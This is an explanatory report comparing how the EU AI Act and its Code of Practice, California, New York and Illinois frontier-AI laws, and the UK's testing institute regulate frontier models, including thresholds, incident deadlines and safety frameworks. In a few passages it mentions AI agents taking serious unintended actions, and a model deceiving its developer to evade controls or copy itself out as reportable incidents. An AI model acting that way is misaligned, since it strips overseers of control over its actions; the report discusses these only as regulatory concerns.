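# Regulatory convergence on frontier AI in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

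## What regulatory convergence is, and who regulates frontier AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies, most of them American, build these models and sell much the same products in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The EU regulates these companies through a binding act, several American states have passed laws though Congress has not, and the UK relies on a government institute that tests models with the developers' consent. Even so, some of the measures look alike. Developers write policies on catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models before release, as a legal requirement in some places and by voluntary agreement in others.

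Regulatory convergence means that the rules of different jurisdictions, or what firms and regulators do under them, become more alike over time. Writers disagree about whether this is happening with frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine state bills, codes and industry proposals up to June 2026. It describes a common core: writing and publishing a safety framework, and assessing and mitigating severe risks. A legal briefing on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, describes the EU, the UK and the US as "heading in fundamentally different directions". CSIS looks at duties on the developers of the largest models, while the briefing looks at each government's whole approach to AI and at what its leaders told the United Nations in September 2026. The briefing also calls California's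 frontier law a proposal, although the governor had signed it a year earlier, so it leaves out some of the best evidence against its own view.

### What can converge

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, define convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time. They measure it by how much the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, falls between two dates. Suppose three governments give developers 10, 20 and 30 days to report a serious incident. If each cuts its limit by five days, every rule gets stricter, but the spread stays at about 8.2 days and the policies have not converged. Such simultaneous tightening can easily be mistaken for convergence in a year like 2026, when several governments were toughening their policies. If the limits move to 15, 20 and 25 days instead, the spread halves and the average stays the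 same. A move to 5, 10 and 15 days also halves the spread but makes the rules stricter on average, which Holzinger and Knill call convergence at the top.

The arithmetic works for deadlines and thresholds, but not for comparing a British testing programme with a European statute. Holzinger and Knill themselves say that one policy instrument can rarely be called stricter than another. The result also depends on the starting date. None of the three jurisdictions had a rule written for frontier models at the beginning of 2023, so the binding European act, taken by itself, moved them apart. The case for convergence depends on the content of the measures that governments and companies have adopted since.

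Political scientists also separate outputs, the policies a government adopts, from outcomes, the effects those policies have. Holzinger and Knill warn that the adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation. For frontier AI it helps to split the matter three ways:

- **Text:** likeness in the wording and content of rules. Utah's failed bill HB 286, for example, used the same two numbers as the laws of California and New York, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
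- **Practice:** likeness in what developers do. The leading American developers, for example, agreed to let government bodies test their models before release when no statute obliged them to.
- **Enforcement:** likeness in what authorities compel. An example would be European and Californian officials each fining a developer for concealing the same kind of incident.

Any of these can occur without the others, and a practice that nobody can enforce may lapse. A mid-September 2026 overview on Mondaq reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to Britain's testers, and that this was the first time a major model had been released that way.

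How much convergence an observer finds also depends on how closely they compare the rules. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012), a survey of research on how policies spread, uses the political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a principle, which gives policy-makers a general direction, and a model, which is one specific option within it. The EU and the American states share the principle of using training computation to decide which AI developers a law covers. Only the American texts share the specific model of a 10^26 threshold combined with a revenue test.

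### Why the law counts computation

A law on frontier models needs a way to identify them. Legislators care about capabilities, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it, and testers disagree about methods. Training computation is easier to establish. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A developer can calculate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, a cluster of 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second. It passes 10^25 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in a little under five months.

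The figure is useful to a legislator because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because computation is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without the law having to list them. CSIS traces the measure to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order's threshold became a reference point for most of the state bills and for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own chapter about frontier models at around the same time. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the measure remains in use.

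A computation threshold works better as a first filter than as a definition of risk, because computation is only a proxy for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Better training methods strengthen this objection because they let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. The EU addressed the problem by letting officials designate a model below the threshold. California considered but dropped a slower process, in which the attorney general would have proposed an extension and the legislature would have had to approve it.

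### The three systems in December 2026

**The European Union** regulates frontier models through the AI Act of 2024, which has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI. The Act also applies to foreign companies that serve the European market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS points out that the Act states these four duties broadly and gives no specific compliance measures. Providers can commit to particular measures by signing the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which they can use to show that they meet the Act. Those that do not sign are still bound by the Act and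 must show compliance some other way. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers and can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

**The United States** has no federal statute on frontier AI. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress was still debating one at the start of December 2026. The administration's main attempts to override state laws have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of them is a statute. The binding rules come from the states. California enacted SB 53, a transparency law, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July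 2026. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the three laws appear deliberately coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding independent audits. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for such access. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal duties, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of its sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

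**The United Kingdom** had no frontier AI act as of late October 2026. Its main institution is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with over a hundred technical experts. AISI tests the most powerful models before release but has no statutory power to demand access to them. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields: the Financial Conduct Authority in finance, the Information Commissioner's Office in data protection, Ofcom in communications, and the Competition and Markets Authority in competition. They apply shared principles of safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability under laws that mostly predate frontier models, such as the Equality Act 2010. They therefore have much more power over how a bank or broadcaster uses AI than over how a developer trains a model. The government moved closer to legislation in October, when it said it would consider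 reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On the same day, the minister for AI, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Later that month the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

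Because these institutions differ so much, a comparison can easily match the wrong parts of each system. The GW commentary argues that a federal draft bill built on the state laws would bring the United States close to the AI Act. But the commentary mostly compares the bill with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which resemble product-safety law, and it concedes that general-purpose models do not fit that pattern. Frontier models are general-purpose models, so the similarity it finds is largely with a part of the Act written for other systems.

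### Rival explanations

Holzinger and Knill list five mechanisms that can make policies converge: imposition by a stronger power, harmonisation through international law, regulatory competition, communication across borders, and independent responses to the same problem. The first two can explain little here, because none of the three jurisdictions can simply dictate rules to the others and no treaty sets common duties for frontier developers. The other three mechanisms give five candidate explanations for convergence on frontier AI.

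Market pressure works through companies, because a developer that sells one product in several markets may find it cheapest to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Gilardi describes the classic case, in which car manufacturers met California's tightened emissions limits so that they could keep selling there. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. He expected the same to happen between countries, and added that exporters that have paid to meet a strict foreign standard have a reason to want it at home too. When the strict market is the EU, this is usually called the Brussels effect. The Mondaq briefing that describes three diverging regimes nevertheless advises British companies to design their governance around the AI Act, saying that this will probably satisfy British and American requirements too. The differences between the laws will lead companies that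 take this advice to behave more alike.

Under shared drafting, the same experts advise several governments. Holzinger and Knill call this transnational problem-solving and place it in networks of specialists who share beliefs about goals, causes and evidence. CSIS favours an explanation of this kind, which it calls coevolution, over a Brussels effect. One of its examples is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. This overlap shows that experts had the opportunity to carry ideas from one text to another, but not which clauses they carried.

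Convergence through common testing starts with technical staff rather than legislators. If government institutes work out together how to measure, for example, whether a model can help with a cyberattack, their methods can become a standard that legislators later write into law. The Cabinet Office says that AISI began evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, so the contact this process requires does exist.

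Legislatures can copy a law more quickly and cheaply than they can draft a new one. Holzinger and Knill expect more copying when lawmakers are short of time or unsure of the consequences, and between places with close cultural ties. By that reasoning, New York should be more likely than Brussels to copy California. Legislators also learn what to leave out. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

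Finally, governments may be responding to the same events. Holzinger and Knill compare this to people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers took serious actions that their operators had not intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported the incidents and the government's response to Parliament on 7 September. Later that month, the president of the European Commission said she would invite the main developers to discuss the pace of their work. In its pure form, this mechanism requires governments to know nothing of each other's choices, which is hard to believe of London, Brussels and Washington. More plausibly, an incident determines when a policy is made, and the policy's content comes from experts, testers or an existing law.

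Each explanation predicts a different trace, though something else can usually leave the same one.

| Explanation | Expected trace | What else could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Market pressure | Companies change their practice in every market before their home governments legislate | Companies acting early because they expect a law at home |
| Shared drafting | Similar texts appear in several places at about the same time, with the same people involved | Separate drafters who all start from the companies' published policies |
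| Common testing | Testing methods match while the laws still differ | Developers supplying the same tests to each institute |
| Copying between legislatures | Later texts reuse earlier wording, numbers or even mistakes | A common source, such as an executive order or a model bill |
| Response to the same events | Policies change together soon after an incident | Plans that were ready beforehand and needed only an occasion |

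### Why likeness does not reveal its cause

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper that compared marriage customs across many peoples. He asked whether the cases were independent, since some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source. Researchers still call this Galton's problem. Anyone who studies regulation can just as easily make the opposite error. The political scientist Colin Bennett, whom Holzinger and Knill quote, warned against inferring from similar policies that "a transnational explanation must be at work".

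Part of the remedy is to distinguish convergence from diffusion. Convergence is a result, whereas diffusion is a process in which one government's choice affects another's, and it may or may not end in convergence. Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill add in *State of the art*, a review of research on environmental policy, that convergence can also come from similar but isolated domestic events. The studies they review do not all agree on its causes. A comparison of thirty countries attributed the similarity of their environmental policies to international organisations and regimes, and ruled out independent reactions to similar problems. A later study of twenty-two policy innovations in forty-three countries also found international influences, but found that independent reactions played an important part too.

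Gilardi divides the task in two. A researcher has to show that governments influenced each other and did not merely suffer the same shock, and then has to show how the influence worked. With enough countries, statistics can help. The usual model looks like this:

policy(i, t) = ρ × Σ w(i, j) × policy(j, t − 1) + β × conditions(i, t) + error

Here policy(i, t) is the policy of country i in year t, and w(i, j) is a weight for how closely country i is connected to country j, for instance through trade or a shared border. The sum is a weighted average of the other countries' policies a year earlier, and β captures the effect of country i's own circumstances. If ρ is clearly above zero, the other countries' choices seem to influence country i's policy. A shock that the model leaves out can also inflate ρ, so a high value does not prove influence. Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins applied this approach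 to economic policy in 182 countries, but three jurisdictions and a few state laws are far too few cases for it.

The remaining method is process tracing, which reconstructs who knew what, and when, from drafts, dates and testimony. It occasionally produces conclusive evidence. Gilardi retells the case of Venezuela, which copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that the Venezuelan law referred to the Mexican constitution and included Venezuela itself on the list.

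No example from frontier AI is as clear, but drafts can still rule out some explanations. The 10^26 threshold in the New York and California laws is weak evidence that either state copied the other, because both could have taken it from Biden's executive order. The revenue test is better evidence, because the executive order had no such test and so cannot be the common source. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to CSIS, and the final version replaced this with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislators may have copied California, or companies subject to both laws may have pressed them to match it. The two texts alone don't show which.

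## How closely the rules match

New York adopted California's revenue test, and the two laws now share most of their wording. The policy analyst Justine Gluck marks their definitions of catastrophic risk as identical in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois used much of the same text and added to it. Comparing these acts with the European and British rules is harder, because most of the European detail is in the voluntary Code and the UK has no equivalent text.

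The table below covers nine provisions. The EU column combines the Act's binding duties with the measures in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and names the Code where it is the only source of a measure. "Large developers" are those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. The Seoul commitments in the British column are pledges that leading AI companies signed in May 2024 at a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea.

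| Provision | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 | No frontier AI act |
| Safety framework | Code: yes | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 | Voluntary (Seoul) |
| Publication | Code: reports go to the AI Office, with public summaries only where needed to reduce risk | Framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | Voluntary (Seoul) |
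| Risk assessment | Yes; under the Code, societal risks too | Large developers, catastrophic risks only | As in California | As in California | Voluntary (Seoul); AISI also tests |
| Mitigation | Yes | As the developer's framework sets out | As in California | As in California | Voluntary (Seoul) |
| Security of model weights | Yes; the Code lists specific measures | Framework must describe the developer's practices | As in California | As in California | Voluntary (Seoul) |
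| Incident reporting | Yes; under the Code, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No duty; under consideration |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly through a general directive | Yes | None in the act | Yes | General employment law only |
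| Outside audit | Code: outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use | As in California | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 | Voluntary testing by AISI |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | None |

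The three state acts match mostly in their text so far, because only California's applied in December 2026. It took effect at the start of that year, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. Governor Hochul signed New York's final text in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires large developers to register from the start of 2027 but doesn't require a framework or audit until 2028. The act sets no start date for incident reports, although Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, gives it as 1 January 2027.

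### Shared headings, different duties

The state laws are most alike on the safety framework. A large developer must write, publish and follow a policy on ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and the risks of using its own models internally. The Illinois list repeats almost word for word the one in the Californian act, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's asks how it "approaches" them. The New York law's sponsor counts the demand for detail among its improvements on California's. Gluck suspects that the change of verb makes no practical difference.

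Under these acts, each developer sets its own thresholds, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own policy. Two companies could therefore comply with the same law while accepting very different levels of risk. The acts also do not stop a developer from releasing a model it considers too dangerous, unless its own framework rules that out. CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's bill banned such releases. The voluntary Seoul commitments are stricter than the statutes on this point, because they still include a pledge to hold such models back.

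Both the EU and the American states require disclosure, but the EU requires much less of it to be public. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a signatory of the Code must give the AI Office a full report on a model before placing it on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish summaries of these documents when that is needed to reduce risks, and models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. In the American states, developers must publish their framework and a report on each new model, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Officials there receive little more than the public does, mainly a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

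Model weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The state acts ask a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but they don't name a single safeguard. The Code is more specific. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four of its requirements against insiders:

- background checks on staff who could reach the weights
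- training in recognising and reporting insider threats
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks of the training data for tampering

Requirements like these help explain why CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. California's legislature, by contrast, stated in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and that the law was needed because not all of them reported enough.

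California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 have similar whistleblower rules. Both require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee who used it, and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm briefing, presents Illinois as going beyond California because of these three requirements, but SB 53 contains them all. SB 53 also lets a court award legal fees to an employee who sues successfully, and can make the developer prove that it had legitimate reasons for how it treated the employee. SB 315's whistleblower section has neither rule, though the law extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to these disclosures. In both states the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. New York's legislators removed their whistleblower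 section before the law was final.

The largest difference falls under the heading "outside audit." The annual audit in Illinois checks whether the developer has complied with the act's framework and transparency duties. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and must assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The act does not require the auditor to test the model, whereas outside evaluators under the Code do, as does AISI in Britain under voluntary agreements. A signatory to the Code can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. A developer could therefore pass the Illinois audit without any outsider having measured what its model can do, and thorough outside testing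 under the Code would not exempt it from the audit.

### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

CSIS examined nine texts and concluded that a common core is emerging. Six are state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, California's vetoed SB 1047, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The others are the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over Google's and OpenAI's internal policies because Anthropic wrote it as a recommendation to legislators and published it while they were debating the main state bills.

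All nine texts contain the four measures of that core: framework, publication, risk assessment and mitigation. Every text except Anthropic's also calls for security measures, and most provide for incident reports and whistleblower protection. CSIS describes the texts as converging on how to govern a model but diverging on what to govern. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how much harm qualifies as a catastrophe.

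The choice of texts favours the first half of that conclusion. All nine are about severe risks from the most advanced models, so provisions on assessing and mitigating those risks are to be expected. Six come from American legislatures whose members could read one another's bills, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent decisions would be. Only three of the nine are enacted statutes, and none is a British law or policy. The finding is still useful because legislators could have agreed on something else, such as licences or strict liability. But the texts agree less on publication than a list of four measures suggests, because the Code requires signatories to publish little.

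The enacted texts contradict CSIS on several details:

- **Start date.** CSIS has SB 53 applying from January 2027, which is New York's date. California's law had by then been in force for a year.
- **Illinois's reporting deadline.** CSIS puts it at 15 days. The act gives developers 72 hours, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that this matches New York. CSIS ended its analysis in June 2026, before the governor signed the bill, and may have used an earlier version.
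- **Smaller companies.** CSIS describes California as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. In all three states, developers below that line have some duties as well.
- **Auditors.** CSIS warns that outside evaluators could face penalties under the Illinois and Michigan bills. The civil penalties for violations in the final Illinois act apply only to large developers.
- **Size of the harm.** CSIS describes the American threshold as more than 50 to 100 deaths *and* more than $1 billion in damage. The enacted laws say *or*, and they count serious injuries along with deaths.

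The error about smaller companies matters most, because it makes the states look further from the EU than they are. None of the other errors affects the list of four measures, but the one about the deadline changes how similar the states look. New York and Illinois now both set a 72-hour deadline and California is the exception, whereas CSIS groups Illinois with California.

### Which models and which harms

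According to CSIS, the EU's basic duties on documentation and copyright policy start at 10^23 FLOP, and its duties for systemic risk start at 10^25. The three states start at 10^26, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and their officials, unlike the AI Office, cannot designate a smaller model. California's Department of Technology will review the definition every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York gave its new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, so its law may come to differ from California's without another vote.

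The states count all the computation used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold even though neither stage does alone. Counting the later stages has become more important as developers have put more of their computation into them.

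The revenue test applies to the company, not the model. A *frontier developer* is anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and a *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small laboratory controlled by a large technology company counts as large. New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research and requires some connection with the state, a requirement that Gluck does not find in California's law.

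According to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, three models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more had used between 10^25 and 10^26. All eighteen or so would be in the EU's upper tier if their developers offered them there, while three would be in the American one. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers rarely disclose their training computation and outsiders cannot estimate it for every model. The ratio between the two counts is also uncertain, because the newest and largest models may be the hardest to estimate.

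The laws differ just as much on harm. In the three states, a risk is catastrophic only if the model would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information already publicly available in similar form.

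The Code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but adds risks to society, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model that was very good at misleading voters would concern European regulators even if nobody was hurt, but it would not be a catastrophic risk under the state acts. A model that carried out a million small frauds without supervision might also fall outside the state acts' definition. Its total damage could exceed $1 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the frauds counted as a single incident.

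### Three developers under each regime

Three imaginary developers show how the thresholds combine. Developer A has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers B and C have each trained one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but B has $300 million in annual revenue and C has $5 billion. All three are independent companies that sell their models in the EU, the UK and the three states. For the table, every state duty is assumed to be in effect.

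| Developer | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Nothing |
| B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $300 million | The same as A | A basic report with each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and whistleblower rules outside New York |
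| C: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion | The same as A | Everything required of B, plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments, and regular reports on internal use; registration in New York and Illinois; an annual audit in Illinois |

In the EU, the three developers have the same duties because the Act's threshold applies to the model, and all three models exceed it. If they sign the Code, they also commit to its framework, its report to the AI Office and its outside evaluations. In the UK, none of them has a duty specific to frontier models, though AISI could ask to test their models.

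The rules diverge most clearly for Developer A, which has all of the European duties and none of the American ones. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports about smaller models, but only from companies that have also trained a frontier model, and A has not.

The American laws cover developer B, though CSIS's account would put it outside them as well. B must publish a report with each new model. The report need only give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. B does not have to write a framework or disclose what it knows about the model's dangers. It must report critical safety incidents within the same time limits as C. But the states' civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows for New York. If B concealed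 an incident, the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty under any of the three acts. In the EU, B could face a fine of up to €15 million, because 3% of its revenue comes to less than that.

Developer C has comparable duties on both sides of the Atlantic to assess and mitigate severe risks, protect the model and report incidents, but the maximum fines differ widely. The EU maximum of three per cent of C's revenue is $150 million, which is 150 times California's maximum for one violation and 50 times the maximum for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois.

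### One theft of model weights

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, developer C discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of its latest model. Nobody has been hurt so far.

The theft is most naturally read as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. A signatory has five days from learning of such a breach to report it, so C must report to the AI Office by Saturday 6 March. C does not have to report the theft in California, New York or Illinois, because each state counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Read literally, the 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not apply either, because it covers a critical safety incident that has already occurred. C could be nearly certain that the thief meant to use the model for an attack and still have no duty under these acts to tell any official in the three states. Britain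 has no reporting duty specific to frontier models, though data protection law could apply if the thief also took personal data.

Now suppose that on Wednesday 10 March, C learns that criminals have used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. This is a critical safety incident under the state laws. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of C having enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. The Code allows ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day limit applies even when the signatory has only reasonable grounds to suspect that the model caused the disruption.

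| Regime | Theft, nobody hurt (discovered 1 March) | Patient dies (discovered 10 March) |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 6 March | 12 March if the attack counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, otherwise 20 March |
| California | No report due | 25 March |
| New York | No report due | 13 March |
| Illinois | No report due | 13 March |
| United Kingdom | No frontier-specific duty | No frontier-specific duty |

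If the attack was still endangering patients on 10 March, C would also have to alert an appropriate public authority within 24 hours under all three state laws.

The EU gives developers longer than New York and Illinois do to report a death that involves no infrastructure, which is consistent with CSIS's claim that the EU allows more time than most of the American bills. The claim is false for critical infrastructure, where the Code's two-day limit is shorter than any of the states' ordinary limits. It is also misleading for stolen weights, because a deadline applies only if an event meets the law's definition of an incident, and developers may never have to report the theft to the states.

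The states also require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. No injury is necessary. A model that copied itself out by deceiving its developer could therefore trigger a report in all three states on the day the developer found out, while a burglar's theft of the same weights would not.

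### What one counts decides the verdict

Because of these differences, two careful readers of the same laws can reach opposite conclusions about convergence. The table below counts the nine provisions in three ways. A *shared heading* means that every regime in the comparison has a mandatory rule or a Code measure on the subject. A *shared duty* means that the rules require the developer to do essentially the same thing.

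| What one counts | Among the three states | Between the EU and the states | Between the UK and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared headings | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | None binding in the UK |
| Shared duties | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | None binding in the UK |
| Models covered | Nearly the same set | About 3 of 18 | None by law in the UK |

Compared by topic, the EU's rules are as close to the US states' rules as those are to one another. The only gaps are whistleblower protection, which New York's act lacks, and outside audits, which California and New York leave optional. Compared by specific duties, the EU matches the states only on the framework, risk assessment and mitigation, and only for risks that both regimes cover. The states also share rules with one another on publication and on describing the security of model weights, but their reporting deadlines and penalties differ. The European and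 American rules overlap on about one in six models.

These scores involve judgement. Someone who treated disclosure to a regulator and disclosure to the public as the same duty would count four duties shared by the EU and the states. But it would be hard to reach seven, or to make the number of models match. Under any reasonable scoring, the regimes agree more on procedure than on coverage.

A compliance department at a company like C will care most about duties, and can prepare much of its European and American paperwork together. The models and harms covered, where the rules are least alike, are a better guide to whether the public in both places has the same protection. The UK has none of these legal duties, but AISI may have tested the same models that the American and European rules cover, so any British convergence is in practice rather than in legal text. That practice is uneven. CSIS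 cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

The overlap in models could also grow without any change in the law. If developer A used ten times as much computation for its next model, that model would reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP and come under the state acts as well. As frontier training runs grow, more of the leading models will pass both thresholds. More efficient training can have the opposite effect by keeping a capable model below 10^26 FLOP and so outside the state acts.

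## How the same experts and company policies shaped different laws

The European and American rules are most alike on the safety framework, which began as a document that AI companies wrote for themselves, and differ most on the computation threshold, first set in a US executive order. Drafts of both are better evidence of influence than the finished laws, because most drafts have a date and known authors.

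### The safety framework, from company policy to statute

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Under each policy, if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from early 2025. Anthropic required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One of Google's thresholds was a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Neither policy required other companies to use the same threshold.

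In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned this practice into a common pledge, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS thinks the text probably came out of several rounds of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. The pledge kept the companies' structure of thresholds and safeguards and added several promises:

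- to publish a framework before the next summit, in France
- to explain how the company chose its thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate
- to say what part outsiders play in assessing the risks
- not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds

No government could enforce these promises, and the text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that, on the summit's last day, 27 countries and the EU also set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds. The American state laws contain no such thresholds.

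In Europe, the Code of Practice introduced the safety framework, which is not among the AI Act's four duties for the most powerful models. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Groups 2, 3 and 4 wrote the chapter on safety and security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, but model providers had special access through workshops that the European Commission planned for them to meet the chairs during each round of drafting. The experts kept the idea of a written framework and made it the means of meeting a legal duty. They also added measures beyond the Seoul text, such as detailed security requirements and full reports to the AI Office.

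Outside advisers also carried ideas between companies and governments. Campos (2025) writes in *The EU Code of Practice* that his organisation, SaferAI, advised governments and their testing institutes, published its own method of managing frontier risks, and helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that signed the Seoul commitments. He considers the Code a large improvement on SaferAI's method.

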